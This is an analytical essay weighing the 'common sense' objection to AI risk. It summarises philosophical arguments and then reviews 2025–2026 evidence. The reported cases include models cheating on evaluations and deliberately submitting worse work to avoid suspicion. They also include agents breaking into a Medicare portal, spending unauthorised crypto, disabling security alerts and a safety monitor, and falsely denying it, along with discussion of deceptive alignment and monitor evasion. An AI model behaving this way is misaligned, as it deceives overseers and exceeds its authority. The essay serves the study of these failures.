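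Pinker thinks the story refutes itself. In a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he says it needs two implausible combinations. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine would have to be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it caused havoc through simple misunderstandings. He adds that intelligence includes the ability to interpret what a speaker intends and to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so engineers couldn't forget to install these abilities in an otherwise intelligent machine.

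ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes Pinker calling a machine that pursued only paperclips "artificially stupid". In his September 2026 letter to Alexander, Pinker still called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a similar argument about a machine that is supposed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. If it couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip, he said, it also wouldn't know which end of a weapon to point at its enemies. A machine that confused would never have become powerful.

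Loosemore's later paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), considers a machine that does understand what people want. It knows that its designers would regard putting people on a dopamine drip as the result of a programming error, and that its own reasoning can go wrong. If it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its conclusions as infallible. Loosemore argues that a machine with that habit would make too many other mistakes to be dangerous. This is a better argument because it doesn't assume that the machine is confused about what people want.

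In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI has another flaw. They think its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon take this to be about general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second premise is that an agent with any level of intelligence could have any goal. They find this plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal the agent already has. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

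Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument also creates problems. An agent with general intelligence might reflect on its goal and decide that endless paperclips are pointless, while one with only instrumental intelligence might be like a chess program, which deals only with chess and so never escapes human control.

### Knowing what people mean and caring about it

The standard reply is in the title of an essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. A genie that grants a wish in a horrible way might understand the wish perfectly but not be trying to do what the person meant. Con artists likewise often understand exactly what their victims want, and use that understanding to rob them.

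This reply works well against Loosemore. He thinks the machine should treat its designers' objections as evidence of a mistake. But if its goal is to maximise a certain measure of pleasure, and drips do maximise it, then the designers made the mistake when they chose the goal, and the machine is right about how to reach it. Similarly, a lawyer who finds a loophole in a contract knows that the other side will be furious, but doesn't conclude from this that the loophole isn't there.

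The reply is based on the orthogonality thesis. As Bostrom (2012) states it in *The superintelligent will*, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal, with some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an agent whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Pinker himself accepts that goals are separate from intelligence. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" to show that an intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone. But if intelligence doesn't supply a desire for power, it presumably doesn't supply a desire to help people either. His point about balancing conflicting goals has the same weakness, because an agent can balance only the goals it has, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have nothing to weigh against it.

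Müller and Cannon's argument is harder to dismiss, because they deny that the ability to reflect on goals can be separated from the rest of intelligence. Still, reflection doesn't always change what people want. An intelligent tobacco executive can understand every argument against selling cigarettes and go on selling them. A takeover might also need only prediction and planning, if the agent could apply them to everything and not just to chess. Anyone who believes this can use "instrumental intelligence" in both premises, but then has to show that such an agent could escape control. Müller and Cannon are right that human intelligence doesn't show this, because humans can also reflect on their goals.

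The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It answers the objection that a very intelligent machine would be bound to see the folly of making paperclips, but it doesn't show that the machines people actually build are likely to have foolish goals.

If understanding isn't the problem, it seems the programmers could just tell the AI to do what they mean. Bensinger objects that they would have to do this too early. As in Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI starts as a "seed", and the programmers have to write its goal in code while it is still too simple to understand "do what we mean". By the time it can understand the instruction, it already has some other goal and no reason to replace it with a better one.

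### Machines that learned language first

Bensinger's objection assumes that an AI gets its goals before it understands people, but today's language models are trained in roughly the opposite order. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing. They then train it to behave as an assistant, partly by having people or other models judge its answers and making highly rated answers more likely. If a user asks, "Could you tell me how to get to the station?" and the model just answers, "Yes," a judge will give this a low rating, so the training directly discourages taking people too literally.

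*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that AI systems have to learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty", so these concepts are available when developers start shaping what the system does. This doesn't guarantee that the system will care about them, but developers no longer need to write a definition of helpfulness in code and hope that nothing is missing.

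In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) concludes that people at MIRI should become more optimistic. He notes that GPT-4 generally did what users intended, not what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he says MIRI also expected it to be hard to write those values down in a form that another machine could use.

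As evidence, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at that kind of task. If a developer can ask a model whether an outcome is good, and the answer is about as reliable as an average person's, the developer has a usable description of human values. Barnett doesn't claim that this makes an AI care about those values.

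Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below the essay that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part had always been getting the right values into its preferences. Another critic said that a program could also phone a random person and ask what was good, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. One of Barnett's defenders called this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the background, whereas a language model can be part of the AI itself and have access to everything the AI is considering.

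Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's allies conceding that neither of them had expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people in science generally. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. That is a good question for both sides, because in ordinary use a system that cares about being helpful behaves like one that only predicts what a helpful assistant would do. As a rough test, one commenter said he would be more hopeful if developers could build models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters for bad requests and answers.

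Judging a system on helpfulness also has a weakness, because the judges can reward only what looks helpful to them. A reply in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* accepts that GPT-4 usually carries out instructions as intended, but warns that a more powerful system might get better ratings by deceiving its raters. To do so, it would need an excellent understanding of what they wanted to see.

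Barnett seems to be right about over-literal machines. Getting an AI to understand an ordinary request once looked like a serious obstacle, but it turned out to be one of the easier parts. His critics are right that this leaves open what a trained system cares about, and MIRI's own case now rests almost entirely on that question. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists the claim that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals" among its main points, but does not list misread orders.

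An example Barnett quotes from a 2017 MIRI research agenda shows how this could happen. Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sex because sex led to children. People eventually worked this out, but they didn't decide that contraception was wrong. They went on wanting what they already wanted. The analogy isn't perfect, because developers can at least try to inspect an AI's motives and correct them partway through, which natural selection can't do.

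### The errand again

Narayanan and Kapoor's errand goes very differently depending on what is wrong with the robot.

Suppose first that the robot misunderstands its owner and thinks "as quickly as possible" means regardless of the consequences. It steals the paperclips, and its owner returns it to the manufacturer. It would misread landlords, guards and officials just as badly, so it couldn't gain power over them. The common-sense objection therefore rules out this version of the story. A more capable robot might still occasionally misunderstand an unusual order, as people do, and the mistake could be serious if the robot controlled something important. But that would be an accident, and the robot would have no reason to fight anyone who tried to correct it.

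Now suppose that the robot understands its owner, but its designers built it to minimise the time until the paperclips arrive. Paying for them means standing in a queue, so the errand takes 30 minutes. Stealing them takes 20, but if the guards catch the robot, they hold it for two hours before it can finish. If p is the chance that they catch it:

Expected time if it pays = 30 minutes

Expected time if it steals = 20 + 120p minutes

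Stealing is quicker on average only if p is below 1/12. Guards would catch a clumsy robot half the time, so it expects stealing to take 80 minutes, and it queues and pays instead. They would catch a skilful robot one time in twenty, so it expects stealing to take 26 minutes, and it steals. Both robots have the same goal, and the clumsy one passes its early tests because it isn't good enough at stealing.

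Bostrom's book describes the same pattern in an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, the AI can do this only by being useful, but once it is capable enough, it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead.

The common-sense objection therefore weakens this version without defeating it. Many machines that follow instructions too literally will reveal the problem early, by doing something absurd that is well within their abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor can also argue that a more skilful robot is a new product, which should start again with minor jobs. That would help if the robot became more skilful between tests rather than during an important job. It would help less if the robot knew about the tests, because it could then take the consequences of being shut down into account.

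Finally, suppose the makers trained the robot by asking customers to rate each errand out of five, and it ended up wanting high ratings for their own sake. It would obey the traffic laws, buy the right size of paperclip and hold the door for the person behind it, just as a robot that wanted to please its owner would. The two would behave differently only if the first found an easier way to get high ratings, such as changing them in the company's database.

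The common-sense objection doesn't apply to this version, because this robot has plenty of common sense and will probably be promoted for it. But the objection's failure isn't evidence that training produces stray goals, or that they would be dangerous. A robot that liked high ratings might be content with them. To argue that a stray goal would lead to a takeover, someone would have to show that the goal was open-ended and that power was a good way to achieve it.

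### When to disobey

A robot sent for paperclips that refuses to steal them has disobeyed its literal instructions, and its owner should be pleased. But suppose the owner phones halfway through the errand and says, "Forget it, come home." The robot infers that the owner is only worried about the traffic and still wants paperclips, so it carries on to the shop. In both cases it acts on its own judgement of what the owner wants. Even if it is right the second time, ignoring an order to stop is a failure of control.

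An agent shows good judgement when it fills in what an order leaves out, as long as the person who gave the order can still correct the result and the agent does not overrule the correction. It should therefore take some orders at face value even if it thinks they are mistaken, especially orders to stop, to give back money or to accept a change to its goals. Obeying those orders too literally would do far less harm than interpreting them cleverly.

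An agent that isn't sure what an order means can also ask. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes AI that carries out limited tasks and can question its user before and during each one, as long as it notices that something is ambiguous. Few people would keep a robot that asked them about every choice of paperclip, so it makes sense to save the questions for actions that would be expensive or hard to undo.

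An agent may also refuse an order that it understands perfectly. If the owner says, "Steal them," and the robot openly refuses, the owner can still switch it off, replace it or go to the shop in person. Similarly, the machine that writes the minister's budget can say that a cut to hospitals is a mistake, or refuse to prepare an illegal budget, and the minister remains in charge. But if it pretends to make the cut and secretly moves the money back, it has taken the decision away from the minister, even if most voters would agree with what it did.

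Better judgement about what people mean can also require giving an agent more power. Narayanan and Kapoor say a model could judge a user's intentions better if it had extensive access to the user's personal information. They think such access would make people less safe, because it breaks the principle of least privilege. A robot with access to its owner's messages would have the information to tell why the paperclips were urgent, but it might also have the owner's passwords.

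## Whether today's AI agents show judgement in real work

According to the common-sense objection, an agent skilled enough to be dangerous would also have the sense not to steal the paperclips. AI agents now do enough real work to test this. Many still lack skill, but others have plenty and still do unwanted things, despite showing signs that they know their users would object.

### Gaming the test

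In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are meant to finish the course quickly, but OpenAI rewarded the agent for its score, which came from hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

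This agent had no concept of a race, and anyone who watched it for a few seconds could see the problem. If every agent that gamed its objective were like this one, Narayanan and Kapoor would clearly be right that such agents will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings.

Some language models game the tests used to evaluate them. In June 2026, the evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in a document quoted by Research & Development World.

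Sol cheated so much that METR couldn't determine how capable it was. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol's result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusts neither number, and adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

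Some models have gone further and tried to hide what they did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This takes some understanding of what an inspector would find odd, which the boat did not have.

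It's hard to say how common such behaviour is. Højmark and colleagues tested two unfinished versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, in settings meant to bring the behaviour out. In 39% to 42% of runs, the model aimed its final action at the grader, the automated process that scores its work. In ordinary training of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, Anthropic found internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when neither the task nor the model mentioned one. Attention to a grader isn't cheating, and the two measurements are very different, so they don't show that the problem is shrinking.

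### Pleasing the grader

Like the robot that wanted high ratings, a model that wants to please its grader can look just like one that wants to do what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and some other authority wants the opposite. In one version the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code and users like single ones.
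2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

If R is the share of answers that use double quotation marks, the measure is:

Gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

Here logit R is the log odds, ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of telling the model what the grader liked, because a capable model might have recognised such a statement as a test.

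The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but it failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other side was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less between versions. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

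Because quotation marks are a low-stakes matter, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the job | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
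|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by 68 for the late version. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

The late version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. More training had made it better at producing whatever the grader rewarded, and a developer who saw only the right-hand column would have thought its character had improved.

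This tells us only a limited amount about the models people use, because the released o3 did go through safety training and the documents described a rather strange world. The documents also don't seem to have taught the late version to break promises, since it was already doing so about as often before it saw them. The documents about honesty did change its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues expect models to seek reward more as companies train them more, because working out what the grader wants earns high scores in almost any kind of task. A narrower trick has fewer chances to earn a reward. If a model makes a million attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind has 100,000 chances. With a thousand kinds of task, it has only 1,000, but there are still a million chances to earn a reward by working out what the grader wants.

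Varied training is the usual cure for narrow tricks like the boat's, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may not cure reward-seeking. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets high marks, which leaves the training nothing to correct. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it fits the o3 results and points to a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. An agent trained on one game's score may well be hopeless outside that game, but one trained for reward on thousands of different tasks has practised being effective in almost any setting.

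They could fairly answer that an effective model isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that optimizes only for high scores will do good work if its grader is good, and nothing in the o3 experiments shows a model trying to take over anything.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI started a public list of its agents' misbehaviour after some of them broke out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the list had 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The list isn't a full count of those affected. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by 26 September the company had warned more than 100 organisations about the activity of misaligned agents.

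One of the best-documented cases involves an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

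Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data was "not particularly sensitive" and sat behind a fairly low fence, which the agent had climbed though it "wasn't asked to" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). A human researcher who couldn't find a figure would normally have emailed the agency or written that the figure wasn't available.

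Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. A third, during a test, spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after concluding that the money was "effectively abandoned". In both cases the model's written reasoning raised the question of whether this was ethical.

These agents seem to have understood what people wanted, like the robot that steals the paperclips because stealing is quicker. However, a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, calls it "the most classic alignment failure of all" when a model finishes a task by getting round its instructions in a way the user obviously wouldn't want. He links this to Bensinger's genie, which doesn't care about what it knows its user wants.

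Two cases from October are harder to interpret because the agents were, in a sense, following instructions. In one, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from feedback that employees had posted in the chat program Slack, and told it not to post anything there while it searched. The agent later switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing the rule against posting. It resembled the over-literal machine of the paperclip story, except that it had first read the rule sensibly. According to Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the agent initially concluded that the rule didn't cover safety alerts, and a helper agent agreed.

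In the other case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. The agent removed the program's safety monitor so that the copy would match, although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

### Competing explanations

OpenAI says the October cases could be "benign" over-persistence, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This would mean the agents gave too much weight to finishing the job and too little to everything else. The alternative is that they tend to avoid being monitored. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company hasn't determined which is right, and OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

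It plans to find out partly with paired evaluations. One natural pair would be two otherwise identical copying jobs, one where the reference version lacks the safety monitor and one where it lacks an ordinary component that the user had been just as firm about keeping. An agent that dropped both components equally often would be copying too faithfully, but one that mostly dropped the monitor would be much more worrying.

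The false denial is hard to explain as excessive zeal, since no instruction called for it. It might have been an honest mistake, as a helper agent did the work, but that doesn't seem very likely because Zorz reports that both agents had treated their instructions as permission to drop the monitor.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) scores such incidents separately for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and for deception. The distinction is useful because an agent that overreaches openly is much easier to correct than one that hides it. The Medicare agent overreached badly, but nobody has reported that it lied. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of scheming or of misleading users in the Hugging Face hack.

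The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio traces the trouble back to training. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that when a scoring program fails to notice cheating, "it pays out anyway", so the model cheats more next time. A little algebra shows how demanding this makes the grader's job. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability h, and a cheat gets full marks unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability d:

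Expected reward for honesty = h

Expected reward for cheating = 1 − d

An agent does better by cheating whenever d, the chance that the grader catches a cheat, is less than 1 − h, the chance that honest work fails. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, the grader has to catch more than one cheat in ten to make honesty the better choice, and if it succeeds 10% of the time, more than nine in ten. Companies train their best models on very hard tasks, so they need graders that almost never miss a cheat. In the hospital-bed case, OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently flag what the agent had done.

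Bengio's explanation is compatible with over-persistence, since rewarding a model for getting past every obstacle is likely to make it persistent. Neither explanation requires the model to want power, but a model with this habit would treat a security team, or a person trying to stop it, as an obstacle to get past.

The cases don't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs, so serious incidents may be very rare. The agent in that case lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and testing. But OpenAI took months to find many of the cases, and people outside the company found others. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had traced nearly 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki to agents,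 which had left links there to help one another with their tasks.

### Work that an expert would accept

Most of the time, the problem people have with AI agents is simply that the work isn't good enough. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test score, the share of tasks an agent gets right, hides much of this problem. They measure whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes, fails in predictable ways and avoids disastrous errors.

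The difference is easiest to see with two imaginary agents that both get 80% of their tasks right. One always succeeds at the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the rest. The other has an 80% chance at every task. Their test scores are identical, but an owner can learn which 80 jobs to give the first agent and then stop worrying. The second will get any particular job right five times in a row with probability:

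0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Princeton University researchers write, in a submission on the security of agents, that agents behave inconsistently, break when the input changes slightly and "cannot tell when they are likely to fail". Their website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covers 15 agents and shows that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. Their paper used only two sets of tasks, and agents have become a lot more capable since it appeared in February 2026.

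Agents are improving quickly at work with a clear standard to meet, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but they do worse without one. In the CRUX study, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents, even though AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians could not. Computers can check a proof but can't reliably check whether a research question was worth asking. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the general point that models may improve quickly where success is easy to measure and stay unreliable where a task calls for social judgement.

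This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will be slow to trust agents with important jobs, since an agent that can't tell when it is about to fail would make a poor chief executive. But this unreliability is less comforting as a protection, because agents also need to be reliable at respecting their limits. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating its limits on each job would be far better at this than most employees. Yet over 10,000 jobs, which a large company could give it in a day, the chance of at least one violation would be 63%.

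### Whether restraint rises with capability

The best evidence that restraint can improve along with capability comes from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is considerably more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI credits changes to the training data and to how it graded the model's work.

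In the o3 run, the model became more willing to break its word to satisfy the grader as its capability rose. OpenAI had left safety training out of that run, but it worked hard on Astra's behaviour. It therefore looks as though capability brings a better understanding of what people want, while restraint improves mainly when developers train for it. The common-sense objection is right about the understanding but wrong to expect restraint to follow automatically. The evidence counts equally against the opposite view, that more capable models are bound to behave worse.

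Astra's improvement also has limits. Astra was the model that removed the monitor in October and denied it. Even with half as many flags per task, there would be one and a half times as many flags in total if people gave the model three times as many tasks. Each violation could also do more harm. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

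OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, mostly in tests where it was instructed to try. Fewer flags can mean that a model behaves better or that the monitors miss more, so nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how much of the improvement is real.

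## Whether testing would stop unsafe systems before they are trusted

A hospital or a bank can test Astra's behaviour for itself instead of relying on OpenAI's claims. It can give the model a minor job, watch what happens and decide later whether to give it a bigger one. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations routinely adopt technology this way. If a robot stole paperclips on its first errand, the organisation would send it back for redesign before trusting it to run a warehouse.

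Testing can stop unsafe AI systems before they are trusted only if organisations give systems more responsibility step by step and a system's behaviour in small jobs is a good guide to its behaviour in large ones. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns the first condition, while their critics mostly doubt the second.

### Hospitals and self-driving cars

Medicine is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of caution. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration supervise medical devices, and complex software is hard to test because nobody can foresee every condition it will meet. The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases shows why hospitals are right to be careful. Its maker, the hospital software company Epic, had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly gave away the answer because doctors use antibiotics to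 treat sepsis. On a real ward, the tool had to raise the alarm before a doctor had noticed anything, when there was no prescription to go by. It also swamped doctors with false alarms.

The tool helps explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, but it is also evidence against staged trust. It passed its developer's tests, and hospitals were already using it on patients when its weakness became known. It passed without any goals of its own or any attempt to deceive, because the tests were easier than the job.

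Self-driving cars are a better example. AlphaZero, a program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because companies had to develop them on real roads and could expand only as far as was safe. Of the four companies that Narayanan and Kapoor compare, cautious Waymo has the best safety record and has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing its cars on its customers, faces lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason for Waymo's success, and they also give some credit to regulators, who could revoke any of these companies' licences.

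Four companies are a small sample, and staged trust is unusually well suited to roads because crashes are easy to see and trace. Even there, it depended partly on companies being honest. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a report that left out the dragging. The car itself couldn't hide anything, because it had no way to tell a regulator from any other passenger and so drove the same way for both.

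### Systems that behave well only in tests

A more capable system might distinguish tests from real use. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well while it is weak or being tested so that it can pursue other aims later. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a more sophisticated worry than over-literal obedience, and they accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. Deceptive alignment is a problem for granting trust in stages because testing removes only the faults it reveals.

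An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of the systems that organisations try out are over-literal and fail each test with a probability of 0.3. Another 1% behave well only while somebody is testing them, so they always pass. The other 89% are sound and always pass too. After 20 tests, the systems that have never failed are:

Over-literal: 10% × 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.008% of the original total

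Deceptive: 1%

Sound: 89%

As shares of the systems that are left:

Over-literal = 0.008 ÷ 90.008 ≈ 0.009%

Deceptive = 1 ÷ 90.008 ≈ 1.1%

Testing has eliminated almost all the over-literal systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and the chance of ending up with an unsafe system has fallen from 11% to 1.1%. But nearly all the unsafe systems that remain are deceptive, so another 20 tests would make almost no difference. After 20 perfect results, people will probably trust these systems with much more.

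This assumes that deceptive systems never slip up. If they gave themselves away in one test out of 50, they would make up about 0.7% of the systems that had passed 20 tests and 0.02% of those that had passed 200. To avoid being caught, a deceptive system would therefore have to be extremely good at recognising tests. Or it could behave well in every job until it was sure nobody could stop it, but then people would be safe for as long as it remained unsure.

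Redesigning the systems that fail can also backfire. Suppose developers retrain every over-literal system. If this works 95% of the time but only teaches the system to behave well in tests the other 5%, the deceptive share rises from 1.1% to 1.5%. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, sees a similar problem in practice. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that companies publish results on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

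### What models do when they recognise a test

Nobody knows whether the true share of deceptive systems is 1%, much more or zero, but models often recognise tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme, in which leading models distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did. The models also tended to overestimate the likelihood that they were being tested.

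Newer models notice more often that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood it was in a test and told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." According to The Information, Anthropic found that Mythos mentioned being tested more often than earlier models did.

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Researchers can check this by finding patterns in the model's internal activity that go with suspecting a test, weakening them and running the same test again. If the model then behaves worse, some of its good behaviour depended on the suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes such an experiment. With the patterns weakened, the model was more willing to help people misuse it, but its deception and power-seeking changed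 little. It still misbehaved less than two older Claude models whose patterns had not been weakened.

Other results show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though not always for the better. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI demonstrated this effect. But *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's paper *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. A model that thinks a situation is invented might see no harm in breaking the rules, much as people do things in video games that they would never do in real life.

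So a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. This makes staged trust less reliable, because a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the model knew it was being tested. But behaving differently during tests is far from showing that a model is waiting for a chance to take power, since it could do so for other reasons.

### Looking inside the model and defending around it

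Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They point out that developers already test powerful models for it, and that better AI helps detect deception as well as carry it out. Developers can also examine a model's internals, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Narayanan and Kapoor add that how much this helps depends on how the system is built and how much people invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

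The Mythos experiment is an early example of this advantage. It also shows a limit, because researchers can weaken only the patterns they have found. If the model behaves the same afterwards, there may be no hidden behavior, or the researchers may have missed the relevant pattern.

Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's defences lie outside the model, so they don't rely on detection alone. A bank that requires two people to approve every large payment is protected against a dishonest clerk without knowing which clerk is dishonest. The same rule would protect it against a deceptive AI, as long as the second approval came from someone the AI couldn't fool or control.

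The AI Futures Project agrees that such defences are valuable while AI is close to human ability. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it thinks they would fail against a far more capable opponent, and illustrates this with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password will probably keep your data safe from an ordinary criminal, but if Mossad, the Israeli spy agency, wants it, Mossad will replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone.

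Even with good computer security, the CIA has to check whether its employees are secretly working for Russia. According to the AI Futures Project, people working on ordinary computer security can skip this kind of check because they can assume that some things, such as Gmail's spam filter, are on the user's side. They can also assume that attackers will spend less than a government would and will never entirely escape or rewrite the law. A hostile superintelligence could break all of these assumptions, so the project would rather make sure that it isn't hostile in the first place.

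The point about the spam filter is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor want simpler AI systems to monitor more capable ones, but a monitor is useful only if it checks carefully. In October, when one of OpenAI's agents considered switching off security alerts, a helper agent agreed that the first agent could do so.

The comparison with Mossad itself is weaker, because Mossad has a budget, laboratories, trained staff and a government that protects them. An AI with Mossad's cunning but none of these would be much less frightening. The comparison fits an AI that has already gained a lot of power, so it can't show how an AI would get past the defences meant to stop it from gaining power. However, an AI company might supply much of what was missing by giving the system computers, money and access to its own code.

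### Releases that skipped the early stages

Staged trust also fails if people skip the stages. The Grok update behind the "MechaHitler" incident of July 2025 went out to millions of users, and the AI Futures Project says nobody had tested it. The update therefore went straight into a role that people had trusted an older version to fill. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a robot that stole to be shut down and redesigned immediately, but the Grok failure did not set its developer, xAI, back very far. xAI was one of the four companies that won US Defense Department contracts that summer.

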